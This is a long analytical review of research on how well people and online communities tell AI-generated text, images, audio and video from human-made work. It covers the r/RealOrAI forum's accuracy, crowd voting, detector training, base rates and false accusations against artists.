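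The nearest thing to a warned community is a five-day trial on a mock social network by La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*. It had 225 human accounts and 80 bots. A survey at the end of each day asked participants which accounts they suspected, and the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy. Even so, 38 of the bots went through the whole trial without a single report, which gives a recall of 52.5%. By the paper's own counts, participants reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots and 35 were people. (It gives precision as 57.5%, slightly higher than those counts imply.)

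Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Of the 30 accounts with one report, 14 were bots, and of the seven with four reports, six were. But repeated reports on the same few accounts don't help find the bots that nobody looks at.

Participants accused 35 of 225 people of being bots, a false-positive rate of about 16%. But only 86 of the 225 took an active part, and an account that never posts is unlikely to attract suspicion. If all 35 accused people were active, the rate among active people was 41%, not far below the share of bots that participants caught. Inactivity may also have lowered the share of bots caught, since each of the four bot campaigns began with only five of its 20 accounts switched on. The trial was also more a test of spotting automated behaviour, such as patterns of posting and following, than of recognising AI prose.

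The highest detection scores come from a game in *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), which put three pupils at a summer camp into a group chat with three AI impostors, each imitating one of the pupils. The pupils voted correctly 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, although a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. These scores are less impressive than they look because three of the five other players were AI, so a random first vote would be right 60% of the time, and each pupil could easily recognise the impostor who claimed to be them.

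The pupils improved, and on the second day they asked more questions that the AI lacked the information to answer, such as "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Messages that exploited such gaps rose from 3% to 15% of the total. That question only works when people share a room, but forum members could ask about their shared history instead. The pupils also found out afterwards which players had been AI. La Gatta and colleagues gave their participants no such feedback, and those participants did not improve over the five days. Most real communities are more like those participants, because they seldom find out whether an accusation was right.

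People made mistakes in other announced tests too. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) mixed 17 people and 19 language models in three-minute group chats and found that the models still sometimes passed for human. In *Human or Not?*, an earlier online game they describe, more than 1.5 million people guessed whether a chat partner was a bot. When it was, players were right 60% of the time. Spotting AI seems no easier when reading a finished discussion than when taking part. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people shown a human thread and an AI thread failed to pick the human one in 39% of cases.

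Taken at face value, these studies suggest that warnings improve detection, since recall was about 31% among Yan's unwarned teams and roughly half on the mock network. But the studies differ in almost everything else, including the models, the rewards and the share of AI accounts. None randomly assigned warnings to some groups and not others, so they can't isolate the effect. Schumacher and colleagues also caution that their players expected AI, while people online normally assume they are talking to a human.

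On a large forum, that expectation would lead to many false accusations. Suppose the moderators of r/changemyview had warned everyone, and members had then flagged comments at the same rates as La Gatta's participants, who reported 52.5% of AI accounts and 16% of human accounts. With 15 planted comments among 7,000 a day, members would have caught about eight of them and falsely accused the human authors of about 1,100 others.

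## How well do people detect AI alone, and does working in groups help?

Researchers in controlled tests ask people outright whether an item is AI-generated, unlike on r/changemyview. Most tests offer two answers and use about equal numbers of AI and human items, so guessing gives a score of about 50%. People usually do better than that, but often not by much, and their scores depend heavily on which items the researchers pick.

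### Images and video

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest image tests in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* Their online game showed each player 15 pictures, drawn at random from about 350 real ones and a larger set from generators such as Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3. In one week of August 2024, some 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were correct. They recognised 63% of the AI pictures but, by the paper's totals, mistook about 40% of the real ones for AI. Two-thirds of the pictures were AI-generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

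The three pictures that fooled the most players were all real photographs. One showed American troops in Afghanistan, and only 12.6% of players recognised it as real, perhaps because of its odd light and a helicopter whose blades seem frozen. Roca and colleagues suspect that people have learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of the popular generators. People who rely on that look would catch many ordinary AI pictures, but they would miss those in an amateur style and wrongly accuse good photographers of using AI.

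Other image tests give very different scores. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures, and they were right 54% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people did far better, recognising about 85% of the AI portraits and 86% of the real ones, although the generators, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, were newer than those in Roca's game. People in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their forties 80.5%. Portraits may be easier, since Roca's players also did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes.

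Accuracy can also depend on which model generated the images. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection experiments, describes one in which people recognised 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. An average accuracy for AI images therefore means little unless the reader knows which images were tested.

For video, *FakeParts* (2025) reports a test in which 80 people each judged 20 clips. About half were real, and the rest were partly or wholly AI-generated. People were right 75.3% of the time. They easily noticed clips in which a model had changed the whole visual style, but often missed small generated patches in real footage. Clips from Google's Veo 2 were also harder to detect because their motion was more coherent, and Google has since released Veo 3.

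### Voices and music

People are no better at detecting AI-generated speech than AI-generated pictures. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which people spotted about 73% of fake voices. In a later experiment with a commercial voice-cloning service, they were right only about 60% of the time. Scam calls may be harder still. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people judged 16 recordings of scam calls and got an average of six right, or 37.5%. Guessing would give eight, so some recordings must have misled people.

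The best-known figure for music comes from Deezer (2025), which announced that 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music. The polling company Ipsos had played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries. All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two were AI-generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

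*97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* explains that the 97% figure counts everyone who misjudged at least one of three tracks, so it is not an error rate per song. Someone who guessed at random on each track would fail this test 87.5% of the time. The participants did worse than that, which suggests that at least one track misled most of them. Three tracks are too few to show whether other AI songs would do the same. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes its own detection and labelling of AI music.

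*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), an academic test with more songs, analysed answers from 308 people who heard pairs of songs. One song in each pair was made with the generator Suno and shared by its users on Reddit, and the other came from a collection of independent artists' music that predates Suno. When listeners picked one song as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for randomly paired songs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time for songs that sounded alike.

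Those percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. All of these were wrong, so only about 34% of all answers were correct. The 66% figure also depends on having a similar human song for comparison, which playlist listeners rarely have.

### Text, and readers who do much better

Most people can barely distinguish AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises older experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50–52% of the time, and others in which readers judged poems correctly 46.6% of the time. More recently, readers in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) rated how machine-made news texts seemed, and their ratings of human and AI texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Text from fairly small models that anyone can download was as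 hard to identify as text from GPT-4o.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer report a large exception. They hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by a model given the same titles. Four readers who never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Five others, who often used chatbots for writing or editing, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only 3–4% of the human ones.

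The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "crucial", and recognised formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The researchers had given them no training and no feedback on their answers.

Five readers are too few to show how common this skill is. The researchers found one excellent reader, then recruited four more with a similar background. All four also did well, so the skill is probably not a fluke, but it doesn't always carry over to a new model. Four of the five had never used Claude. Three of them still caught nearly all of the Claude articles, but the fourth's recall fell to 80% and their false-positive rate rose to 30%. Another reader caught 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had told that model to sound human.

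Long professional experience with a kind of text may not be enough to tell whether AI wrote it, either. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reports that 17 members of a medical school admissions committee correctly identified the authorship of 56% of personal statements.

### When a vote helps

Combining several people's verdicts can produce a better answer than any one of them would give. Suppose five people judge a picture independently, and each is right 65% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

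0.65⁵ + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² ≈ 0.76

The three terms are the chances that five, four and three people are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 65% to about 76%, and with 25 such people it would reach about 94%. People who guess at random gain nothing from voting. If each person is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy of a group of five to about 32%.

The gain also depends on people making different mistakes. If all five always gave the same answer, their majority would be right 65% of the time, the same as one person. Partial overlap in their mistakes also removes much of the gain. Suppose two-thirds of the pictures are easy, so that each person is right about them 80% of the time, and the rest are polished fakes that each person gets right only 35% of the time. Each person still averages 65%, but a majority of five is right about 94% of the easy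 pictures and 24% of the hard ones, or 71% overall. A huge crowd would be right only about 67% of the time, because it would get nearly every easy picture right and nearly every hard one wrong.

Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, found this problem in practice. They paid people online to judge 96 video clips from two research collections, with ten people judging each clip separately. Three-quarters of the clips had altered sound, pictures or both.

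| | One person's judgement | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Altered clips caught, AV-Deepfake1M collection | 45.3% | 27.8% |
| Altered clips caught, Trusted Media Challenge collection | 63.3% | 55.6% |
| Real clips called altered, either collection | 22.5% | 8.3% |

Voting reduced the share of real clips labelled fake, but it missed many of the fakes. On the first collection, most people thought most of the altered clips were real, so they outvoted those who had noticed something. The researchers also counted a five-to-five tie as "real", which made the vote less likely to label a clip fake. If half the clips had been real, voting would have left accuracy on the first collection almost unchanged, at about 60%, and raised it on the second from 70% to 74%. The 8.3% is also imprecise because it represents one real clip out of 12 in each collection.

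In the first collection, 97% of the altered clips got a flag from at least one of the ten people. But lone sceptics are often wrong. If each of ten people independently flags 22.5% of real clips, about 92% of real clips will also get at least one flag. A single suspicion is therefore useful mainly to a community that can investigate it, as listeners did with The Velvet Sundown.

Voting worked much better for Russell's five experienced readers. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles, which o1-pro had written. In one batch, one reader caught none of the AI articles, but the other four each caught between 87% and 100%, and the majority was right about every article. If the five had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have caught about 97% of the AI articles in that batch, so the result suggests that these readers had different weaknesses.

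Pooling people's judgments has had mixed results for AI-generated faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) mention one study in which it improved accuracy and another in which it gave ordinary observers no advantage.

### Does discussion do better than a vote?

In a discussion, someone who has spotted a real fault can explain it and may persuade the rest, but people can also persuade each other of a wrong answer.

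Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, tested whether group discussion helps people detect AI-generated text. In the study, 49 freelancers each read 14 three-paragraph news articles and tried to identify the one paragraph in each that a model had written, so guessing would score 33%. They first worked alone and then discussed the same articles in groups of two or three. In groups whose members could talk only to each other, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8%.

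Lee and colleagues didn't compare discussion with a vote. By a rough calculation, three independent people with 45.8% accuracy would reach about 50% by voting, if their wrong answers were evenly split and they settled ties at random. Two people voting this way would gain nothing. Discussion therefore seems to have helped, but the freelancers were also seeing each article for the second time, and nobody measured how much they would have improved by rereading it alone. The paragraphs came from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old models.

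Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect discussion to help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) cites several studies in which the average of answers agreed on by small groups was more accurate than the average of a large crowd of independent people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another in which a minute of discussion improved the combined answer. However, those groups formed their views separately, which commenters in a long thread rarely do.

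### What if people see a machine's estimate?

In a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues, people judged deepfake videos better when they could see a model's prediction, but a wrong prediction could mislead them. Members of a group who rely on the same detector can therefore make the same mistakes. If five people all defer to one detector, their vote gives little more information than the detector's answer.

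*Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore favours collecting human and machine judgements separately and combining them afterwards. A forum could do this by asking members to vote before showing them a detector's score. Few forums do this, and it becomes impossible if a member pastes a score into the first comment.

The 2026 portrait study found that leading AI models had become more accurate than young adults, but that people's confidence was still a better guide than the models' to whether their answers were right. Someone who trusts a model most when it reports high confidence may therefore accept its mistakes.

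Lee and colleagues added a chatbot to half their groups' discussions. It asked questions, such as why someone had ruled out a paragraph, without suggesting an answer. People in those groups questioned one another's reasoning more and agreed more often. They scored 57.4%, compared with 54.8% for the groups without the chatbot, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What training adds

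Gray and colleagues, in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, gave people five minutes of training that pointed out faults such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth and let them practise on up to 20 faces with feedback. They tested ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. Trained ordinary people caught 51% of the AI faces, compared with 31% for an untrained group. Super-recognisers caught 64% with training and 41% without it.

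Part of that gain came from people becoming more willing to call any face fake. A second experiment avoided this problem by having participants view a real and an AI face side by side and choose the fake. Training raised ordinary people's scores from 42% to 48%, which is still no better than guessing, and super-recognisers' scores from 54% to 64%. The faces came from StyleGAN3, an older kind of generator, and the training only works on faces with visible faults.

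Professionals may gain more from a longer lesson. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, taught 32 American intelligence analysts for half an hour using 57 example images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by about 14 points. Earlier training studies had often found the reverse; in one, people got nearly 20 points better at catching AI faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones.

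Practice may explain some of the analysts' improvement. They had all judged 40 images before the lesson, and no comparison group judged both sets without the lesson. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), more than 15,000 people began by calling 63% of images fake, but this tendency weakened after only a few images. A similar change among the analysts would have raised their accuracy on real images even without the lesson.

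Written advice alone seems to help little. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which a checklist of visual signs, without examples or feedback, brought no significant improvement. Wikipedia's field guide does include examples, but nobody has tested whether reading it makes editors more accurate. Long sessions may undo some of the benefit of practice. Readers in *Can Humans Tell?* improved over their first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they became less accurate and answered "fake" more often. Moderators working through long queues may do the same.

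Experienced listeners also did better in the music test. After adjusting for other differences between listeners, Figueiredo and colleagues found that people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly, compared with those who had played for less than a year. Knowing about AI music services was associated with about 2.4 times the odds. These are associations, so they don't show that music lessons would teach someone to recognise Suno's music.

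### What the tests leave out

In nearly all these experiments, people judge an item without seeing an account, date or name. They therefore can't trace its source or check for an online footprint, the methods that supplied the best evidence in most of the documented exposures. For example, a search for a town that didn't exist did more to expose Margaux Blanchard than the style of the pitch. Elmas likewise notes that earlier research typically gave people a fixed set of items and explicitly asked for a judgment on each.

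Searching can also mislead people. Kamali and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which looking up false news stories online sometimes made people more likely to believe them.

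## How accurate is a forum devoted to telling real media from AI?

Elmas's study of a year of activity on the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI is probably the best measurement so far of how well an online community tells AI media from real media under its usual conditions. Unlike people in most laboratory tests, the forum's members can search the web and talk to one another, and the right answer later becomes known for some posts.

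People post an image or video there under one of two tags. The [HELP] tag means the poster doesn't know whether it is AI-generated and wants opinions. TechRadar's *I've spent a year watching Reddit users ask ‘is this AI?’* describes members of a similar forum, r/isthisAI, asking whether someone had faked photographs of damage to a rental property, whether a person their relative was dating existed, and whether the puppy they were about to buy was real.

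Nobody has a definitive record of which posts on such a forum show real media and which show AI-generated media. Elmas first tried to build one from watermarks and original sources that commenters had found, but gave up for two reasons. The comments that supplied this evidence also shaped the forum's verdict, so the verdict would naturally match the record. The evidence was also available only for the easy posts.

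Someone who posts a [GUESS] challenge is supposed to know the answer already. A bot that helps run the forum asks the poster for the answer in a private message and keeps it hidden for 12 hours. The forum's rules forbid revealing it in the comments. The bot also publishes a community prediction, a score for how strongly the thread as a whole leans towards AI. Elmas compared that prediction with the poster's answer on 285 posts.

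| | Forum said AI | Forum said real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI posts | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| Real posts | 55 | 111 | 166 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 285 |

The forum was right about 206 of the 285 posts, an accuracy of 72.3%. It identified 95 of the 119 AI-generated items, a recall of 79.8%. Of the 150 items it called AI, 95 were, a precision of 63.3%. It also called 55 of the 166 real items AI, a false-positive rate of 33%. Someone who answered "real" every time would have been right 58% of the time, about 14 percentage points less than the forum. With only 285 posts, chance alone could have moved the forum's accuracy by about five points either way.

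The forum made more than two false accusations for every AI item it missed. Its "real" verdicts were therefore more reliable than its "AI" verdicts, and 82% of the posts it cleared were real. The underlying scores distinguish AI posts from real ones somewhat better than the verdicts do. A randomly chosen AI post would have a higher score than a randomly chosen real post about 80% of the time. Members could reduce false accusations by requiring a higher score before they call something AI, but they would miss more AI items.

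These results depend on the posters' own accounts of whether their items were real. Only about 37% of them answered the bot's message, and Elmas suspects that those who did were unusually confident about their items. Someone who took a photograph knows it is real, but someone who found a clip elsewhere may wrongly believe it is real, and the forum's correct verdict is then scored as an error.

People also choose challenges that they expect to fool others, so they rarely post a clip with a generator's logo in the corner or a holiday photograph that nobody would doubt. Members would presumably find ordinary items easier, but they also examine posts more closely than people scrolling through a feed.

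### One commenter against a whole thread

Elmas claims in the title of a paper that humans cannot detect AI-generated media but communities may. For the first half of that claim, Elmas looked at 685 comments that gave reasons for their view, on 205 [GUESS] posts with known answers. In 594 of them the commenter clearly chose AI or real, and 66% of those choices were right. Elmas says that always answering "real" would have scored higher, at 69%.

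Individual commenters were far from reliable, but their 66% accuracy was considerably better than they would have achieved by always answering "real". Although 130 of the 205 posts (63%) were real, the baseline should count comments, because the 66% does and some posts attracted more comments than others. Elmas's figures for precision and recall imply that about half of the 594 comments were on AI posts, so always answering "real" would have been right for only about half of them.

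In the same figures, individual commenters caught 78% of the AI items, almost as many as the forum as a whole (80%). But they wrongly called about 45% of the real items AI, compared with 33% for the forum. The thread seems to help mainly by clearing real items that some of its members doubted.

The forum's 72% accuracy is still a modest gain for a crowd. If three people judge independently and each is right 66% of the time, their majority will be right about 73% of the time, so the forum does about as well as three such people, however many commented. The gain may be small because commenters follow earlier verdicts, or because some items fool nearly everyone. Elmas can't separate these explanations, but plans to compare the first verdict in each thread with those that follow. Elmas also contrasts the forum's 72% with the 62% that players scored in the image game by Roca and colleagues, though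 the two groups judged different items.

Elmas then asked whether a majority of the commenters who gave reasons became more accurate as their number grew.

| Comments giving a reason and a clear verdict | Posts | Majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2, both agreeing | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

Elmas concludes that pooling helps once enough people give explicit reasons. The high accuracy in the last row is based on only 27 verdicts, 23 of them correct, so the true rate for such posts could plausibly be anything from about 68% to 94%. Elmas also left out tied votes, including 19 of the 45 posts with two comments.

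The drop at three comments is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Elmas attributes it to the commenters' tendency to call items AI, which easily produces a two-to-one majority against a real item, and nine of the 11 errors in that row were real posts that the majority called AI. But across all posts with three or more comments, the majority was right on 32 of 47, or 68%, which is hardly different from the 65% for a single comment. Posts that attract four or more reasoned comments may also contain more obvious evidence to begin with, which would raise the score without any benefit from pooling.

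### What the same error rates would mean on an ordinary feed

About 42% of the scored posts were AI-generated. If only 5% of 1,000 items were AI-generated, people with the forum's error rates would correctly identify about 40 of the 50 AI items, but would also call about 315 of the 950 real ones AI. Only about 11% of their AI verdicts would be correct, compared with 63% for the scored posts.

However common AI is, an "AI" verdict from this forum multiplies the odds that an item is AI by 2.4, which is the recall (79.8%) divided by the false-positive rate (33.1%). If the odds were 1 to 19 before the verdict, they become 2.4 to 19, so the item is still probably not AI.

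Whether 5% is realistic depends on the platform and on how people reach the content. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* classified the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. The paper reports 4.9% for Instagram, but the counts in its table come to 19 out of 690, or 2.8%. At 2.8%, the precision in the example would be about 6%.

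Later samples contain much more AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) labelled 177 of 500 social media posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, though it found some of the posts by searching for risky topics. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, classified 59% of the videos TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts.

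| Sample | Share of AI items | Precision with the forum's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram search results in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, higher figure | 4.9% | 11% |
| TikTok search results in the same study | 25% | 45% |
| Posts in *Drowning in AI Slop* | 35% | 57% |
| Scored posts on r/RealOrAI | 42% | 63% |
| TikTok videos for new accounts, reported by Constantin | 59% | 78% |

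These shares are rough because the people who labelled the posts could also be fooled. *Drowning in AI Slop* describes its AI count as probably too low, since it counted only posts with clear signs of AI and set aside 14 as unclear.

The table also uses the same error rates for every setting, though they would probably vary. Most real items on a feed are unremarkable, and few people would call a blurred shot of a birthday party AI. If viewers wrongly called only 1% of real items AI and caught 80% of the AI ones, precision would be about 80% even if only 5% of items were AI. If they wrongly called 4% of real items AI, precision would fall to about 50%. When AI is rare, then, a community's precision depends mostly on how often it mislabels real items. The r/RealOrAI figures can't show how often that happens on an ordinary feed.

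### What commenters go by

To study people's reasoning, Elmas took comments that gave a verdict followed by a word such as "because" or "since". These made up about 15% of the top-level comments with a verdict. Two people labelled 150 comments by hand to show which language models were best at sorting comments by the kind of evidence they used, and language models then sorted the comments. Of the 10,745 comments left after off-topic remarks were removed, 53% called the item AI, 36% called it real, and the rest were undecided or blamed something else, such as Photoshop.

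A comment could use more than one kind of evidence.

| Evidence in the comment | Share of comments | Share of those comments that said AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual cue | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| Whether the scene, or a reason for making it, is plausible | 20.7% | 57.2% |
| Consistency between frames or images | 10.4% | 48.3% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their faults | 8.1% | 37.8% |
| Personal expertise in the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% |
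| Source tracing | 3.9% | 31.7% |

Commenters relied mostly on perceptual cues, some of which pointed to AI much more often than others. When commenters mentioned the sound, such as a robotic voice, 74% concluded that the item was AI. The figure was 66% for faults in hands, faces and limbs, and for blurring or waxy surfaces. Commenters used lettering and lighting about equally often to argue that an item was AI and that it was real, since they can cite a garbled shop sign as a mark of AI or a legible one as proof that the scene is real.

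The three rarest kinds of evidence in the table were each more than twice as common in comments that said "real" as in those that said "AI". Source tracing appeared in 5.8% of "real" verdicts and 2.4% of "AI" verdicts, personal expertise in 7.0% and 2.9%, and knowledge of AI in 12.1% and 5.8%. As an example of personal expertise, someone who keeps horses may recognise an odd gait that looks impossible to other people.

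Searching probably favours "real" verdicts because a real photograph often has an original online, with a date and a photographer's name. Finding that original largely settles the matter. A newly generated image may have no earlier copy, but a search that finds nothing proves little, since many real photographs have never been online before.

Elmas suggests that people who know about AI may be better at spotting false accusations. The figures don't establish that, partly because Elmas's category for AI knowledge includes the argument that a clip is older than any generator that could have made it. That argument can only support a verdict of "real".

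The table shows what people concluded, not how often they were right. Elmas describes source tracing as one of the most reliable strategies. That is plausible given how the best-documented fakes came to light, but Elmas does not check how often each kind of evidence led to the right answer. The sample for source tracing would have been small, since at a rate of 3.9%, only about 27 of the 685 reasoned comments on posts with known answers would have traced a source.

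The 3.9% is probably too low. In the hand-labelled sample, the models recognised only 14 of the 20 comments that traced a source, so the true share could be nearer 5%, although Elmas had filled that sample with difficult comments. The forum's rules also discourage links under [GUESS] challenges, because a link to the original would give away the answer. Members may therefore be able and willing to trace sources more often than their comments show.

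### When one person finds the source

Source tracing can matter even if hardly anyone does it, because one successful searcher can post the link for everyone else. If each commenter independently has a probability p of finding the source, the chance that at least one of N commenters does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each comment independently has a 3.9% chance of containing a source, a thread with six comments has a 21% chance of containing at least one. The chance rises to 55% with 20 comments and reaches 90% with 58. A long thread is therefore likely to contain a source even though a typical member never looks for one.

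When one forum member finds the right answer, the others still have to recognise it. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, tested this with 296 people and two kinds of puzzle. Fewer than one in five people could solve the hard version of either. The first puzzle was to find a loop through a network that visited every point exactly once, which is hard to find but easy to check. When people who had failed saw a correct loop, 88% accepted it. The second was to choose a winning move in a strategy game, which is hard both to find and to check. Only 36% of those who had failed accepted the right move.

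Amir and colleagues then used these results to simulate groups of different sizes. Larger groups were always more likely to reach a correct majority on the loop puzzle, but for the game that chance peaked at 12 members and then fell. By that point the group almost certainly included someone with the right answer, but each new member was more likely than not to judge it wrongly.

When a forum member links to the original photograph, anyone can open it and compare the two pictures. A remark that the shadows fall at the wrong angle doesn't offer that direct comparison. But members can vote on a link without opening it, and Elmas warns that one convincing but mistaken source can sway a thread as easily as a correct one.

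#### Do threads favour good evidence?

Elmas thinks source tracing is how the forum improves on its individual members. The evidence comes from 821 short thread summaries that a language model writes and the bot publishes. Source tracing appears in 20.6% of these summaries, compared with 3.9% of individual comments. Elmas calls this a 4.3-fold rise, which is the increase relative to the starting figure. The rate in summaries is 5.3 times the rate in comments.

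Part of the rise occurs simply because a summary covers several comments. As calculated above, any six comments have a 21% chance of including at least one that traced a source. If a typical summary covered six comments and mentioned every source traced in them, the share would almost exactly match the one Elmas found, even if the community gave sources no special weight. Six is only an illustration, but even a fairly short thread would produce the effect.

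Arithmetic can't explain everything, though. Almost every set of six comments would also include a perceptual cue, yet only 68.8% of the summaries mention one, slightly less than the share of individual comments that do. The summaries evidently leave out a lot of talk about hands and shadows while keeping the links. Members may have found the links more persuasive, or a language model asked to summarise a discussion may tend to pick out concrete facts.

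The summaries also can't show whether sources made the verdicts more accurate. Of the 821, 774 are about [HELP] posts, where nobody knows the right answer and posting a link doesn't spoil a game. A test would need [GUESS] threads in which a source appeared partway through, to see whether the verdicts changed afterwards and in which direction.

### A year of growing suspicion

Over the year, the forum became more likely to call real items AI. This is a narrower finding than the decline Elmas describes in the introduction to the paper, whose title ends with "For Now". If nothing had changed, a trend this strong toward calling real items AI would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). In three months of late 2025 and early 2026, the average score on real posts reached 46–51%, so the forum was close to evenly split on them.

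Overall accuracy showed no statistically significant fall (p = 0.22), but the 285 posts, about 24 a month, are too few to reveal a small change. If the false-positive rate rose by ten percentage points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by about six points, which a sample this size could easily miss. The data are compatible with a slow decline in accuracy. They are also compatible with the forum becoming readier to label items as AI, catching more AI items but also mislabeling more real ones.

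Members may have grown warier because generators improved, or because the forum's habits changed. The posts may also have changed. People who notice that the forum mistakes strange but genuine photographs for AI may submit more of them, which would raise the false-positive rate even if members judged exactly as before. Elmas acknowledges that an observational study can't separate these explanations.

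An experiment supports the idea that seeing AI media makes people doubt real media. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, divided 100 people into two groups. One began with AI-generated videos and the other with human-made ones, and then both watched human-made videos. The group that began with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgement, even though the researchers had clearly told them that the first videos were AI-generated. The experiment measured what people reported feeling shortly afterwards, so it can't show that a year on r/RealOrAI, where regular members see a great many fakes, has the same effect.

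Elmas recommends that such forums publish their error rates so that members can see when they are more confident than accurate. Another suggestion is to pin an automatic reverse image search to every new post so that members don't have to run one themselves. This would suit [HELP] posts, where people want the answer, better than [GUESS] posts, where finding it too quickly spoils the game.

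## How often are real people and real media wrongly accused?

Nobody knows how often communities wrongly accuse people of using AI. In a scored test on r/RealOrAI, Elmas measured a false-positive rate of 33%. Outside such tests, false accusations are hard to count because accused people can seldom prove that they did not use AI.

Many cases are never settled. In 2026, the games publisher Square Enix revealed the cover of its *Kingdom Hearts Collection*, on which Donald Duck had three fingers on one hand and four on the other. Within hours people were calling it AI-generated, according to Creative Bloq's *The Square Enix AI fiasco*. The company said its team had made mistakes and had used no generative tools. People remained suspicious even after three revised versions of the cover. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so a researcher could not count the accusation as correct or false.

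*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 Reddit posts by students who said they had been falsely accused of cheating with AI, and 33 about students who had cheated and been caught. These counts don't give a rate of false accusations, because innocent students have more reason to post and some of the 108 may not have been innocent.

### Accusations on art forums

The study of art subreddits by Matatov and colleagues is the best early count of accusations. It covers about 5.9 million image posts from 57 of the 140 art subreddits the researchers identified. They searched for 68 keywords, mostly phrases containing "AI" and names of image generators, and used a language model to classify whether each matching comment implied that the posted picture was AI-generated. The model's labels matched the researchers' on 84 of 100 comments from people other than the poster. The search would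 miss an accusation that used none of the keywords, such as "no human drew those hands".

Researchers found 7,322 comments alleging AI use on 4,375 posts, which made up less than one in a thousand image posts. On 87% of those posts, the poster had not mentioned AI before the commenter did. About a fifth of the posts drew their first accusation within an hour.

Openly AI-generated posts peaked in August 2022 and then declined. Accusations rose at about the same time but stayed relatively high for longer. Commenters may have become too suspicious, or people may have stopped admitting that they used AI. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't check whether the accusations were true. Accusing comments also became more negative, especially in forums with no rule on AI, where the negative share rose from 28% in early 2023 to 51% at the end of the year. In forums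 that banned AI, it rose from 39% to 42%.

Accused posts also tended to have more upvotes and comments. A larger audience raises an honest artist's risk of being falsely accused, even if no viewer is especially suspicious. If each viewer independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a false accusation, a picture seen by 100 people has about a 10% chance of attracting at least one, and a picture seen by 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

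### How accused artists defend themselves

In 2022 the moderators of r/Art banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a book cover that they took for AI work. According to Artnet News, Moran had spent about a month on it and offered them the Photoshop files, whose separate layers show something of how the artist built up the picture.

In 2023, people accused the Japanese manga illustrator Rui Araizumi of selling a booklet of AI art at Comiket, a comics fair in Tokyo, because the artist had posted pictures in a different style from usual. Araizumi responded with videos of the drawing process and screenshots of the layers, which Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) treats as proof that the accusation was false.

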